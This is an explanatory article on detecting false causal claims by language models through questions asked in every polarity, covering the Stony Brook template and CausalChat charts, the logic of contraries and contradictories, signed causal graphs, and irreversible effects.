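# Asking language models causal questions in every polarity to detect and reduce false causal claims

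## Causal claims, language models and the proposal to ask in every polarity

A causal claim states that changing one variable changes another, for example that smoking raises the risk of lung cancer or that having more doctors in a county lengthens residents' lives. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, readily answer causal questions, but some of the causal relations they assert do not exist. In 2023 researchers at Stony Brook University in New York proposed checking these claims using only the model itself, by asking it the question in every polarity (does higher A cause higher B, does higher A cause lower B, does B cause A, and so on) and comparing the answers. They hoped that agreement among the answers would make a causal claim more credible and that disagreement would reveal problems.

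### A county graph with doubtful arrows

An analyst in a public health office might want to know what shortens lives in some American counties. The analyst has a table with a row for each county and a column for each variable. A variable is anything that can differ from county to county, such as life expectancy, the violent crime rate, the share of people in fair or poor health, or an index of how good the local food supply is. *CausalChat* (Zhang, Kota and colleagues, 2024), a later paper from the Stony Brook group, used tables of this kind covering more than 3,000 counties.

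A program has turned the table into a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows, called edges, run from causes to effects. The analyst doubts the edge from the food index to the violent crime rate. This edge represents the claim that improving a county's food supply would change its violent crime rate.

Suppose that counties with worse food do have more crime. Food might still have no effect on crime. Poverty could cause both, and new grocery stores would then leave the crime rate unchanged. In that case poverty would be a confounder, a third variable that influences both of the others and can make them look causally linked. Alternatively, a bad food supply might weaken social ties in a neighborhood, and weaker ties might raise crime. Social cohesion would then be a mediator, a variable through which the cause acts. Food would affect crime, but in a graph that includes social cohesion, the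 arrows should run from food to social cohesion and from social cohesion to crime.

In practice the distinction soon becomes hard to draw. *An Explainable AI Approach to Large Language Model Assisted Causal Model Auditing* (Zhang, Fitzgibbon and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the method, asked OpenAI's GPT-4 for mediators and confounders of this pair. GPT-4 put poverty first among the mediators and socioeconomic status first among the confounders, though the two are very nearly the same thing. If poverty is a mediator, better food reduces poverty and thereby crime, but if poverty is only a confounder, an analyst who recommends grocery stores as a crime policy has made a mistake.

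The doubtful arrow quite possibly came from PC, an algorithm named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. PC starts with a line between every pair of variables. It then deletes the line between any two it finds to be statistically independent, either outright or once it holds some other variables fixed. That leaves a skeleton of lines without arrowheads.

To add the arrowheads, PC looks for triples in which A and B each connect to C but not to each other. Three arrangements produce the same pattern in the data: A → C → B, A ← C ← B, and A ← C → B. In each, A and B are correlated, and the correlation vanishes once C is fixed (A ⊥ B | C). In the fourth arrangement, A → C ← B, A and B are independent in the simplest case, and fixing C makes them dependent. PC can therefore recognize this arrangement and draw its arrows. It can then direct a few other edges, because pointing them the other way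 would create a cycle or another such triple. The remaining edges stay undirected, even with more data of the same sort. *Causal Discovery with False Positive Error Control* (2026) states more generally that, without additional assumptions, it is often impossible to identify the true graph any further.

PC gets other arrows wrong. It assumes that no two variables share an unmeasured common cause, which is unlikely to hold for county statistics, and its independence tests make mistakes when data are limited. Because a causal graph of this type may not contain a cycle, one arrow that points the wrong way can also force the algorithm to reverse later arrows that it would otherwise have got right, as Zhang and colleagues explain.

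Kitson and Constantinou (2026), in *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery*, tested this on 26 benchmark graphs, pooling PC with two other algorithms. The algorithms found 80% of the true edges but gave the right direction to only 77% of those they found, even though the data were clean and synthetic, with no hidden confounders. A pool of three language models, working from the names and descriptions of the variables, found only 60% of the edges but gave the right direction to 96% of those. So it is sensible for the analyst to ask a language model which way an arrow should run. People still build systems on this idea. *Schema-Guided LLM Verification and Conflict Resolution between LLM-Based and Data-Driven Causal Discovery* (2026) describes a system that keeps the edges on which a model's graph and a data-driven graph agree, and settles the disputed ones with a score that combines statistical fit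 with the model's judgment.

Whether the arrow belongs in the graph at all is a different question, and here language models do much worse.

### Hallucination, and seeing causes that are not there

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. In *A Novel Approach to Eliminating Hallucinations in Large Language Model-Assisted Causal Discovery*, Sng, Zhang and Mueller (2024) use the usual division into factuality and faithfulness hallucinations, which they take from a survey by Huang and colleagues. Factuality hallucinations contradict the facts. Faithfulness hallucinations depart from the instructions, the material supplied, or the rest of the model's own output, and they include logical inconsistencies.

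A model's claim that good grocery stores cause violent crime is presumably false. If one answer affirms that the food index affects crime and the next denies it, the model's answers contradict each other. Looking for such contradictions is attractive because it requires no knowledge of crime. But a model can repeat the same falsehood without ever contradicting itself. Sng and colleagues use "hallucination" only for logical inconsistency, so their hallucination rates do not count false statements.

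Causal hallucination is narrower. It is the factual error of asserting a causal relation where there is none. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Is ChatGPT a Good Causal Reasoner?*, used the term for a pattern they found when they asked OpenAI's models whether one event in a text had caused another. In one collection of news stories, GPT-4 judged 94.7% of the causal pairs correctly but only 41.4% of the non-causal pairs, so it asserted a causal link in most of the pairs that had none.

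The September 2026 survey *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yan and Hu) repeats an explanation for this behaviour from Gao and colleagues. Models learn from text, which is full of phrases like "lead to" and "therefore" but rarely states that two events had nothing to do with each other.

The survey calls this a possible explanation, which seems right, but it cannot fully explain the results. On another dataset, Gao and colleagues found that text-davinci-002, an early OpenAI model, recognized only 18.5% of the causal pairs and correctly rejected 95.2% of the others. GPT-4 recognized 84.8% and correctly rejected 57.5%. Yet both models learned from human text, which presumably had the same gap in it. Gao and colleagues suspect that the later stages of training, in which human preferences shape a model's answers, contribute to the difference.

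Models also differ in the kind of causal error they tend to make. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Mitigating Causal Bias in LLMs via Potential Outcomes Framework and Actual Causality* that GPT-3.5-turbo consistently over-attributed causation, while Qwen2.5-14B, a Chinese open-weight model, missed real causes, often replying that the context was too limited to judge. A smaller Qwen model missed causes in short texts and invented them in longer ones.

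These studies concern events in a passage of text, whereas the analyst's question concerns variables in a graph. The closest evidence is in *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues, 2026), where 12 open-weight models were asked, for every ordered pair of variables in six published graphs, whether A directly causes B. The models drew far too many edges. They asserted a direct edge 40.0% of the time when the reference graph had only an indirect path from A to B, 36.0% of the time when the true arrow ran from B to A, and 28.2% of the time for the remaining pairs without an edge. When they were wrong about indirect or reversed pairs, they usually reported a confidence of at least 80 out of 100. Larger models scored better on five of the six graphs but still drew too many edges.

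Some of those "false" edges may be defensible, since a published graph reflects its makers' choices about what to include. But the pattern fits what Kitson and Constantinou found in their language models, where 31% of the false edges joined variables linked only through a mediator and another 30% joined variables with a common cause. The models seem to detect that two variables are related and report this as direct causation, which would lead them to accept an edge from food to crime.

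Giving a model the evidence does not reliably prevent false causal claims. In *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) gave three 2024 models lists of patients in which recovery was equally common with and without a treatment (for example, 40% either way). Asked to rate the treatment from 0 (useless) to 100, the models gave average ratings of 76, 41 and 33. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that these ratings may partly reflect a tendency to avoid the ends of the scale, but that seems unlikely to fully explain an average of 76. In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026), models inferred unsupported relationships more often than human participants did, and most models favored whichever option had more positive statements supporting it.

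### Two hypotheses in one sentence

Zhang and colleagues observed that a plain question of the form "Does A cause B" can draw a false answer even inside a sophisticated prompt. So they wrote a template that puts the question "in all possible polarities", with ten questions for each edge, and asks the model to rate each proposed relation. For the analyst's edge, the model rates whether a higher or lower food index causes higher or lower violent crime, taking each combination separately, and then does the same with crime as the cause. The other two questions are general, one in each direction, and cover only whether changing one variable changes the other.

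Zhang and colleagues give their reasoning for the template in one sentence. They hypothesize that asking from multiple angles can "elevate confidence in the chosen relation" and "expose conflicts associated with it". Their paper is mostly about charts for displaying the ratings.

The two hypotheses need quite different support, though they sound closely related. Part of the hypothesis about conflicts is a matter of logic. If two answers cannot both be true, at least one is false, whatever the facts about food and crime. The open questions are how often a model's errors produce such a conflict, and whether the rule for reading the answers flags real contradictions or merely odd-looking combinations.

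No such logic stands behind the hypothesis about confidence. Ten answers may fit together because the relation exists, or because the same mistaken association in the model produces all ten. To find out whether agreement deserves any confidence, someone has to compare the relations on which a model agrees with itself against relations whose truth is already known. (It might also be that the analyst simply feels more confident after seeing ten answers line up. That would be easy to achieve and, taken alone, worth very little.)

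Zhang and colleagues describe their aim as "to lower the probability of false conclusions". There is more than one way to do that.

The method might detect doubtful answers. If the ratings for the edge from food to crime conflict, the analyst knows to examine that edge more closely. This is useful only if flagged answers are wrong more often than unflagged ones. Kumar and colleagues used a similar filter, though their prompts varied the amount of guidance and not the polarity. When they kept only the edges that at least four of five prompts supported, the larger models' graphs became 44.7% less dense, but the share of edges that were correct rose only from 25% to 33%. The filter also removed some true edges.

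Correcting an answer is harder, because a false "yes" has to become a "no" and the final answers have to be right more often than the first ones. As Kumar and colleagues point out, rescaling a model's stated confidence does not change a wrong label. Zhao and colleagues, who documented the Qwen models' caution, built a procedure that can change the verdict. They put two opposed questions to a pair of models, collecting ten answers to each. One asks whether the later event occurs given that the earlier one happened, and the other asks whether it would still have occurred without the earlier one. The procedure declares a causal relation when the later event occurs in a larger share of answers to the first question than to the second. On texts sorted by length it reached 72.5% accuracy, a modest gain over the 69.1% from a simple vote between the same two models.

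Finally, a method might prevent errors, so that the model makes fewer false causal claims, including on questions that nobody checks. Asking ten questions cannot do this by itself because it doesn't change the model, but training can. The September 2026 survey by Zhao and colleagues describes work in which small models showed less causal hallucination after further training on carefully chosen examples of step-by-step reasoning.

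On this view, the 2023 template only detects conflicts. The analyst has to make any corrections, and can redirect the edge, gather more data or test a further hypothesis. In a later paper whose title refers to eliminating hallucinations, Sng and colleagues had models debate each edge before a third model gave the final ratings. Inconsistencies fell, but they add that this "does not imply that the debate approach was accurate" about which variables cause which.

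## The ten questions and how their answers are read

Auditing the edge between two variables, A and B, takes ten questions. Either variable could be the cause, so the model gets five questions for each direction. One is a general question, and the other four are level questions, which specify whether each variable is higher or lower. The model answers each question with a rating from 1 to 4.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the template with an edge that few people would dispute, between the percentage of a county's residents in fair or poor health and the county's life expectancy. The last column of the table gives the ratings expected if poor health lowers life expectancy and life expectancy has no effect on health.

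| | Relation to rate | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changing percent in fair or poor health causes a change in life expectancy | high |
| 2 | Higher percent in fair or poor health causes higher life expectancy | low |
| 3 | Higher percent in fair or poor health causes lower life expectancy | high |
| 4 | Lower percent in fair or poor health causes higher life expectancy | high |
| 5 | Lower percent in fair or poor health causes lower life expectancy | low |
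| 6 | Changing life expectancy causes a change in percent in fair or poor health | low |
| 7 | Higher life expectancy causes higher percent in fair or poor health | low |
| 8 | Higher life expectancy causes lower percent in fair or poor health | low |
| 9 | Lower life expectancy causes higher percent in fair or poor health | low |
| 10 | Lower life expectancy causes lower percent in fair or poor health | low |

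So three ratings should be high and seven low. Questions 3 and 4 describe the same relation from its two ends. If A raised B instead, questions 2 and 5 should be rated high in place of 3 and 4.

The low ratings for questions 6 to 10 depend on the assumption that life expectancy has no effect on health. We can't infer from the fact that poor health shortens lives whether longer lives change the share of people in poor health. They might well, since a county where people live longer has more old residents, who are more often in poor health. A model could therefore reasonably give question 7 a rating of 2.

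### What the number means

The 2023 prompt defines a rating of 4 as "strong or most likely" and leaves 1, 2 and 3 undefined. This definition conflates the size of an effect with the probability that it exists. For example, the evidence could make it nearly certain that a few more doctors lengthen lives by some weeks, but only as likely as not that some pollutant shortens lives by years. The prompt doesn't specify which of these claims should get the higher rating.

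GPT-4 seems to have used both meanings. It gave question 1 a 4 because overall health "heavily" influences life expectancy, which is about the size of the effect. It gave a 2 to the claim that a lower food index causes more violent crime and called this a "somewhat plausible link", which is about probability. From the ratings alone, an analyst can't tell whether GPT-4 considers the effect of food on crime small or probably nonexistent. This ambiguity is serious for a method meant to catch nonexistent relations, because a small effect may still belong in the graph.

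Zhang and colleagues changed the wording in *CausalChat*, released as a preprint in 2024 and published in a visualization journal in 2025. The new prompt first tells the model it is an expert in a named domain, such as public health. It then phrases the relation as a question ("Does higher A cause lower B"), whereas the old prompt gave a statement to rate. All four points on the scale now have labels: 1 is "not significant", 2 "doubtful", 3 "significant" and 4 "highly significant".

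The labels at least define a 2, but they don't separate size from probability. "Doubtful" refers to whether the relation exists, while "significant" could mean that an effect is large, important, or statistically significant. An effect that is certain but tiny still has no obvious place on the scale. Sng and colleagues' work appeared in the same year as the preprint but used the 2023 wording, so a 2 in their charts answers a somewhat different question from a 2 in *CausalChat*.

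The published version of *CausalChat* adds repetition, because language models' output is partly random and the same prompt can produce different ratings. Zhang and colleagues run every rating prompt ten times, which gives a hundred ratings per edge, and keep the most frequent score for each prompt. This technique, called self-consistency, shows how stable the answer to a single question is, such as question 3. Checking whether that answer fits with the others requires comparing it with the answers to questions 2 and 4, as the template does.

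Keeping only the most frequent score also discards information. Six 4s and four 1s produce the same bar in the chart as ten 4s, although an analyst would want to know about the four 1s. Zhang and colleagues show the spread of scores for some prompts in an appendix, but the chart the analyst uses doesn't include it.

The stated purpose of the questions changed too. The 2024 preprint presents the two 2023 hypotheses, about confidence and conflicts, as things the approach does. The introduction to the published paper includes neither, and instead gives the benefit of the questions as helping to reveal the broader context of a relation. However, Zhang and colleagues still use the level questions later in the paper to check whether GPT-4 is logically consistent.

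### The Causal Debate Chart

Zhang and colleagues plot the ten ratings in a bar chart called the Causal Debate Chart. One variable is on the left and the other is on the right. The bars come in five pairs, and each bar's length shows the rating that the variable on its side received as a cause. The top pair, in grey, shows the two general questions. The four colored pairs show the level questions, with one color where the cause is higher and another where it is lower. Each colored pair appears to keep the levels fixed and swap cause and effect, so "higher poor health causes lower life expectancy" is opposite "lower life expectancy causes higher poor health".

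The analyst looks at the grey pair first. In the health example, poor health received a 4 as a cause of life expectancy, and life expectancy received a 2 as a cause of poor health. Zhang and colleagues say poor health wins the debate and has causal dominance, meaning it gets higher ratings as a cause than the other variable.

Zhang and colleagues next use the colored pairs to check whether the model is consistent "as opposed to hallucinating". The bars for questions 3 and 4 are long on the side of poor health, as they should be. The bars for the pairs in which both variables are higher, or both lower, are short on both sides. Zhang and colleagues treat this chart as a good example of a solid causal relation.

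In the chart for the food index and violent crime, by contrast, all the bars are at 1 or 2, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that there seems to be no direct causal relation in any polarity. They add that the support is not an absolute zero, but the scale starts at 1, so no chart could show a zero. Their conclusion is useful to the analyst who doubted the arrow from food to crime, and it is quite possibly right. The chart also shows why dominance alone is not enough to infer a cause. If one variable had a 2 and the other a 1, the first would dominate, but the sensible conclusion would still be that neither causes the other.

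Weak ratings can prompt a search for a confounder. In one worked example in *CausalChat*, an imaginary epidemiologist doubts the edge from a county's education index to its opioid dispensing rate. The chart slightly favours education as the cause, but none of the bars reaches the top rating. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that a confounder is more likely, and when the epidemiologist asks for one, GPT-4 suggests socioeconomic status. The inference is reasonable if the data show a correlation that direct causation doesn't explain. The weak ratings alone give reason only to doubt direct causation, since two unrelated variables would get them too.

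Dominance also doesn't show whether the cause raises or lowers the effect. In another 2023 example, the food index has a mild effect on school grades. According to the caption, this effect is positive, so the food index should have its longest bars where both variables are higher or both are lower. But the bars that Zhang and colleagues cite as coherent evidence join a higher level of one variable to a lower level of the other, which would fit a negative effect. This may only be a slip in the description. Someone checking only which side has the longer bar would find the food index ahead and would have no reason to notice the mismatch.

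(They also report that some of these bars are 2.5 times as long as their partners. No two whole numbers from 1 to 4 have that ratio, so GPT-4 must have given at least one fractional rating. *CausalChat* more cautiously describes the bars as indicators of a level and not as precise values.)

### From a chart to a verdict

In 2023 the analyst read the chart by eye. Sng and colleagues needed to classify many charts, so they wrote down a three-step rule that labels each one as causality, no causality, or hallucination (their term for a logical inconsistency).

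1. Compare the two general ratings. (a) If they are equal, whether weak or strong, there is no causality. (b) If both are weak, there is no causality. (c) If both are strong and one is stronger than the other, there is causality.
2. Apply the same logic to the level ratings.
3. Draw a conclusion. (a) Make sure that the chart contains no logical inconsistencies. (b) Make sure that the same variable dominates throughout, or that neither does, by counting the pairs in which one variable dominates the other. (c) If the chart passes both checks and the general and level ratings agree about dominance, the verdict is causality or no causality. (d) If the general and level ratings disagree about dominance, the model is hallucinating.

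The rule doesn't say which ratings count as weak. Zhang and colleagues treat 1 and 2 as weak, which leaves 3 and 4 as strong. With that division, step 1 gives these results for the sixteen possible pairs of general ratings:

| | B rated 1 as cause | B rated 2 as cause | B rated 3 as cause | B rated 4 as cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rated 1 as cause | no causality | no causality | no clause applies | no clause applies |
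| A rated 2 as cause | no causality | no causality | no clause applies | no clause applies |
| A rated 3 as cause | no clause applies | no clause applies | no causality | B causes A |
| A rated 4 as cause | no clause applies | no clause applies | A causes B | no causality |

Half the table is empty because it has no entries for pairs with one strong and one weak rating. The missing pairs include 4 against 1, the clearest result that two general questions can give, and 4 against 2, which Zhang and colleagues used to introduce causal dominance. Taken literally, the rule identifies causality only when the two ratings are 4 and 3, which is the smallest possible difference between unequal ratings.

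Sng and colleagues almost certainly did not intend this. The obvious fix is to find causality whenever the ratings differ and the higher one is strong. Under that rule, ratings of 3 and 2 count as causality but ratings of 2 and 1 do not, and readers can only guess whether Sng and colleagues drew the line there. This omission matters because the paper's main results are counts of these verdicts.

Clause 1a has a different problem. Two ratings of 4 indicate strong support for causation in both directions, but the rule converts them to "no causality". *CausalChat* gives obesity and depression as a pair in which each can cause the other over time. For such a pair, the verdict can reasonably mean at most that neither direction is favored. A causal graph without cycles can't include both arrows, so the analyst has to do something about the edge, but deleting it because of this verdict would be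 a mistake. Zhang and colleagues instead split the causal model into two graphs, one for each direction.

Step 2 is harder to apply than it sounds because there are four pairs of level ratings, and they are not expected to agree. In the health example, two of the colored pairs favor poor health and the other two are weak on both sides, which means no causality under clause 1b. If clause 3b required all four pairs to agree, it would reject the chart that Zhang and colleagues present as exemplary. Presumably the variable favored by more pairs counts as dominant, but the rule gives no threshold and does not mention ties.

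The count also doesn't distinguish positive effects from negative ones. If a model gave A a 4 for raising B and also a 4 for lowering it, and gave B only 1s as a cause, A would dominate in every pair. Catching this is left to clause 3a, a general instruction whose one example is that high A causes low B and low B causes high A. These two statements are opposite each other in the chart and differ only in which variable is the cause. The rule doesn't specify whether they contradict each other or describe variables that act on each other.

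If a chart fails clause 3a but its general and level ratings agree about dominance, neither 3c nor 3d applies. The hallucination verdict depends entirely on a mismatch between the two groups of ratings.

Both hallucinations that Sng and colleagues show as examples are mismatches of this sort. In a chart from Mixtral 8x7b, an open-weight model from Mistral, neither variable dominates in the general ratings, but the debt-to-income ratio dominates in the level ratings. With GPT-3.5, violent crime dominates in the general ratings but not in the level ratings.

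Such a mismatch deserves a second look, but a one-point change on a vaguely labelled scale can produce it. If a model's level ratings favor A and its general ratings are 4 and 3, the verdict is causality. If the 4 becomes a 3, neither variable dominates in the general ratings, and the verdict becomes hallucination. This sensitivity is a good reason for the ten repetitions in *CausalChat*.

### Asking for the variables in between

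When a chart is full of weak bars, the analyst still has to explain the correlation, so the method includes follow-up questions about mediators and confounders. In 2023 a single prompt named a relation, such as "lower food environment index causes higher violent crime rate", and asked for a rating, a list of mediators and a list of confounders, with each item marked weak, medium or strong. Zhang and colleagues found that adding "for a county" made the lists more concrete, and that asking for confounders produced richer results than asking for covariates, a looser term.

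GPT-4 listed poverty, educational attainment and health outcomes, in that order, as mediators for this relation. It listed socioeconomic status, urban or rural setting and public policy, in that order, as confounders. Urban setting is a sensible suggestion because the analyst can check it against data. If cities have both worse food and more crime, the correlation should be weaker among counties that are equally urban.

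*CausalChat* uses separate prompts for confounders and mediators and defines each term. It also prompts GPT-4 for the direction in which each mediator would have to change to produce the stated effect, such as a fall in social cohesion.

Despite the definitions, GPT-4 listed substance abuse and mental health as both confounders and mediators of the relation between food and crime. It also gave socioeconomic status as a strong confounder and economic disadvantage as a strong mediator, repeating the overlap of 2023. In a graph without cycles, a variable can't play both roles, because a confounder has an arrow into the food index, a mediator has an arrow from it, and both arrows together would form a loop. The analyst has to choose one role for each variable, and the original ten ratings can't help because they all concern food and crime. One option is to ask ten new questions about food and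 substance abuse.

The follow-up prompts in *CausalChat* also presuppose the relation in doubt. They give GPT-4 its expert role, state the relation as a premise ("Given the cause-and-effect relationship"), and then ask what explains it. The effect is clearest when the relation is implausible. When Zhang and colleagues asked about a higher percentage of people in poor health causing higher life expectancy (question 2 in the table of ten), GPT-4 called the relation "counterintuitive" but then treated it as a hypothetical scenario and described mediators that would make it possible, such as better access to healthcare.

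Zhang and colleagues see this as a strength, because the mediators suggest what a policymaker could do. Officials could open more clinics in counties where many people are in poor health, and life expectancy there might rise. That is fine as policy advice but muddled as an answer to the causal question. If officials open the clinics because people are ill, the clinics are a mediator on a path from poor health to longer lives. If the clinics open for some other reason, they are a separate cause that counteracts poor health, and poor health has not lengthened anybody's life. GPT-4's answer describes how high levels of both variables could occur together, which is a weaker claim than that one causes the other.

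In 2023, GPT-4 also explained how violent crime could lead to a low food index (through a lack of public services) and how it could lead to a high one (through public policy and law enforcement). Since a model can explain both a relation and its opposite, its explanations are poor evidence for either. This limits their use to an analyst who finds the ratings inconclusive.

### The missing "does not"

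The template varies only the direction of the relation and the levels of the variables, although the 2023 paper promises "all possible polarities". Each of the ten questions contains a claim that one thing causes another. None contains an explicit negation, such as "a higher percentage in fair or poor health does not cause lower life expectancy", or a claim that the second variable stays the same. Adding a negation of each claim would double the set to twenty.

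The level questions offer some protection against answer bias, the tendency to say yes because of how a question is worded. A model that rates every claim highly will affirm that poor health both raises and lowers life expectancy, and its chart will look obviously wrong. But a model may overrate only the claims that sound plausible. If it has learned the false claim that A lowers B, it can rate questions 1, 3 and 4 highly and the other seven low, which is the same chart that a true relation should produce. Asking the model to rate a denial would at least test the false claim in another form. If the model gave 4 both to "higher A causes lower B" and to "higher A does not cause lower B", the analyst would know that one of the two ratings had to be wrong.

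## Which causal answers contradict each other

A claim and its explicit negation are contradictories, meaning that one must be true and the other false. Many statements that sound equally opposed are only contraries, which can't both be true but can both be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contradiction* (2006) gives the example of a dog, which can't be both black and white but may be neither.

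This difference determines which pairs of answers reveal an error. Two yeses reveal an error whether the statements are contradictories or contraries, but two noes reveal one only if the statements are contradictories. A model that denies both that a dog is black and that it is white may be right, because the dog may be brown.

The Stony Brook template contains no explicit negations, so no two of its ten questions are contradictories. Some pairs are contraries, and others only appear to be.

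### Five ways to oppose a claim

The claim that more doctors in a county cause longer lives has the form "higher A causes higher B". Five simple changes can each turn it into something that sounds like its opposite.

| Change | Resulting claim | Relation to the original claim | What the relation depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny it | More doctors do not cause longer lives | Contradictory: exactly one of the two is true | Both claims mean the same counties, period and comparison |
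| Flip the effect | More doctors cause shorter lives | Contrary: not both true, possibly both false | The effect runs one way, in one population |
| Flip the cause | Fewer doctors cause longer lives | Contrary: not both true, possibly both false | The effect runs one way, in one population, and is reversible |
| Flip both | Fewer doctors cause shorter lives | Follows from the original, and the original follows from it | The effect runs one way, in one population, and is reversible |
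| Reverse the direction | Longer lives cause more doctors | Independent | Nothing, but it becomes a contrary if feedback is impossible |

Flipping the effect and flipping the cause produce two wordings of the same claim, that doctors shorten life. If doctors make no difference, both wordings are false, and so is the original claim that doctors lengthen life. A model can therefore consistently answer "no" to both "does A raise B?" and "does A lower B?", though answering "yes" to both is usually a contradiction.

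The reversed claim concerns a different effect. Counties where people live long may attract doctors, since older residents need more care, but whether they do doesn't determine whether doctors lengthen lives. All four combinations of yes and no answers to the two claims are therefore possible.

Treating every conflict between answers in different polarities as an error requires four assumptions: that raising A always pushes B in the same direction, that lowering A undoes what raising it did, that B does not affect A, and that all the answers concern the same population and period. The last assumption goes back to Aristotle, who ruled out only that something both holds and does not hold of the same thing at the same time and in the same respect.

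### What a plus sign means

Researchers have worked out much of this logic for signed causal graphs, in which an arrow carries a plus if the cause raises the effect and a minus if it lowers it. Wellman (2013), in *Qualitative Probabilistic Networks for Planning Under Uncertainty*, a paper much older than its online date, defined the signs for variables that are either true or false. A has a positive influence on B if

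Pr(B | A, x) ≥ Pr(B | not A, x) for every x,

where x is any state of the other variables. In words, B is at least as likely with A as without it, whatever else is the case. For a negative influence the inequality points the other way, and a question mark stands for an influence of unknown direction.

If A has no influence on B, the two probabilities are equal, so both "at least as likely" inequalities hold. By this definition, then, A influences B both positively and negatively exactly when it doesn't influence B at all. An analyst who got a yes to both questions probably wouldn't read the answers that way. In ordinary speech, "more doctors cause longer lives" implies that they do so at least somewhere. If the definition also requires this, the positive and negative claims are contraries, as in the table.

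VanderWeele and Robins (2009), in *Properties of Monotonic Effects on Directed Acyclic Graphs*, gave the signs an explicitly causal meaning. They write an outcome Y as a function of A, its other direct causes, and a random term that covers everything else about the individual case. A has a positive monotonic effect on Y if raising A never lowers Y, whatever values the rest take. A single person whose Y falls when A rises violates this condition, and nobody can verify that it holds, because we observe each person at only one level of A. VanderWeele and Robins add a weaker version in which, for every threshold y, the probability that Y exceeds y never falls as A rises, with the other direct causes held fixed. Researchers can test this version if they have data on every variable in the graph.

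If A meets neither the positive nor the negative condition, the arrow is "without a sign". *Causal Diagrams*, a guide for epidemiologists, explains that an unsigned arrow shows only that a causal relation is present.

"A raises B" and "A lowers B" can both be false, either because A has no effect on B or because its effect has no single direction. The general question, whether A affects B at all, distinguishes these two cases. The three yes-or-no questions together allow eight patterns of answers.

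| Does changing A change B? | Does A raise B? | Does A lower B? | Can all three answers be true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | Yes, if the effect is positive |
| yes | no | yes | Yes, if the effect is negative |
| no | no | no | Yes, if there is no effect |
| yes | no | no | Only if the effect has no single direction |
| yes | yes | yes | Only if the answers refer to different comparisons or groups |
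| no | yes | no | No |
| no | no | yes | No |
| no | yes | yes | No |

The last three patterns are the most useful to an analyst because they are contradictions whatever the shape of the effect. If A raises or lowers B, then changing A changes B. So if a model answers that A raises B and also that A has no effect on B, at least one of those answers is wrong.

The same logic sets a limit on answers that come in degrees. If a model gave probabilities instead of ratings, they would have to satisfy

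P(A raises B) + P(A lowers B) ≤ P(changing A changes B),

and the two sides would be equal if the effect could only run one way. Probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6 pass this test and describe a model that suspects an effect but can't tell its direction. Probabilities of 0.6 for "raises" and 0.5 for "lowers" fail it, although neither is anywhere near a definite yes. There is no comparable test for ratings from 1 to 4, because nobody has defined what two 3s add up to.

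The level questions are useful even when nobody doubts the causal arrow between two variables. *Practical Causal Evaluation Metrics for Biological Networks* (2025) describes a test in which two graphs connect a pair of variables by identical sets of parallel paths. Every path is positive in the reference graph, and the researchers flip the sign of some paths in the other. Two standard measures of structural error stay at zero throughout, although the second graph may reverse the sign of the overall effect. Asking only general questions would miss the same error. (That paper uses "polarity" for the sign of an effect, a narrower sense than in the Stony Brook work.)

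### Effects that change direction

Suppose B is 10 when A is low, 8 when A is medium and 12 when A is high. B might be the rate of a disease and A the intake of a nutrient that people need in moderation. For someone in the middle, raising A to high increases B by 4, and reducing A to low increases B by 2. "Higher A causes higher B" and "lower A causes higher B" are then both true for them, although the table of five oppositions lists these claims as contraries. For someone at the low end, a small increase in A lowers B by 2 and a large one raises it by 2.

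A bare sentence such as "higher A causes higher B" might mean that every increase in A raises B, that some increase does, or that increases raise B on balance. Which answers contradict it depends on the meaning intended.

If the sentence is about every increase in A, "raises" and "lowers" are both false of this J-shaped effect, and "changing A changes B" is true (the fourth pattern in the table of eight). If it is about some increase in A, "raises" and "lowers" are both true (the fifth pattern). A model that switched readings between questions could produce almost any chart without making a false statement about A and B.

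The choice also affects the explicit negation, which seemed the safest of the five oppositions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Traditional Square of Opposition* lists "Every S is P" and "Some S is not P" as contradictories, but "Every S is P" and "No S is P" only as contraries. So the contradictory of "every increase in A raises B" is "some increase in A does not raise B". A model may well treat "higher A does not cause higher B" as meaning that no increase in A raises B. That is also false in the J-shaped case, because increasing A from middle to high raises B. The model could then correctly answer no to both the claim and its apparent negation.

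If the sentence means "on balance", the two claims are contraries again, since an average can't go up and down at once. The answer then depends on how many counties start at each level of A. If seven of ten counties have low A and three are in the middle, raising A by one step in each makes B fall by 2 in the seven and rise by 4 in the three, an average fall of 0.2. If six are low and four are in the middle, B rises by 0.4 on average. Moving one county reverses the correct answer, even though the effect of A on B at each level hasn't changed.

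### Changes that cannot be undone

The chart legend in *CausalChat* (Zhang et al.) uses one color for a "higher or increasing" level of the cause and another for a lower or decreasing one, but a higher level is not the same as an increase. "Higher" compares two levels that a county might have, so on this reading "more doctors cause longer lives" and "fewer doctors cause shorter lives" describe the same comparison. "Increasing" describes a change over time, so an increase and a decrease in doctors are separate events and need not have opposite effects.

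The philosophical paper *Irreversible (One-hit) and Reversible (Sustaining) Causation* defines irreversible causation. Suppose moving X from x₁ to x₂ causes Y to move from y₁ to y₂. The relation is irreversible if moving X back to x₁ at any later time can't return Y to y₁. For example, five years of heavy smoking may cause lung cancer, which five years without cigarettes will not remove.

The paper's social example is closer to the analyst's county data. In a region where wages and marriage rates are high, wages fall and marriages become rarer. Attitudes to marriage then change, so marriages stay rare even when wages recover. Two level questions would be whether falling wages cause fewer marriages and whether rising wages cause more. The correct answers would be yes to the first and no to the second, although by the table of five oppositions a yes to either should imply a yes to the other.

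Irreversible effects can also mislead algorithms. If falling wages make marriages rare, and marriages stay rare while wages go on rising and falling, the data will show little or no correlation, and a program could conclude that wages never affected marriage. A language model that said falling wages affect marriage but rising wages don't would be right, even though its answers would look inconsistent and disagree with the data.

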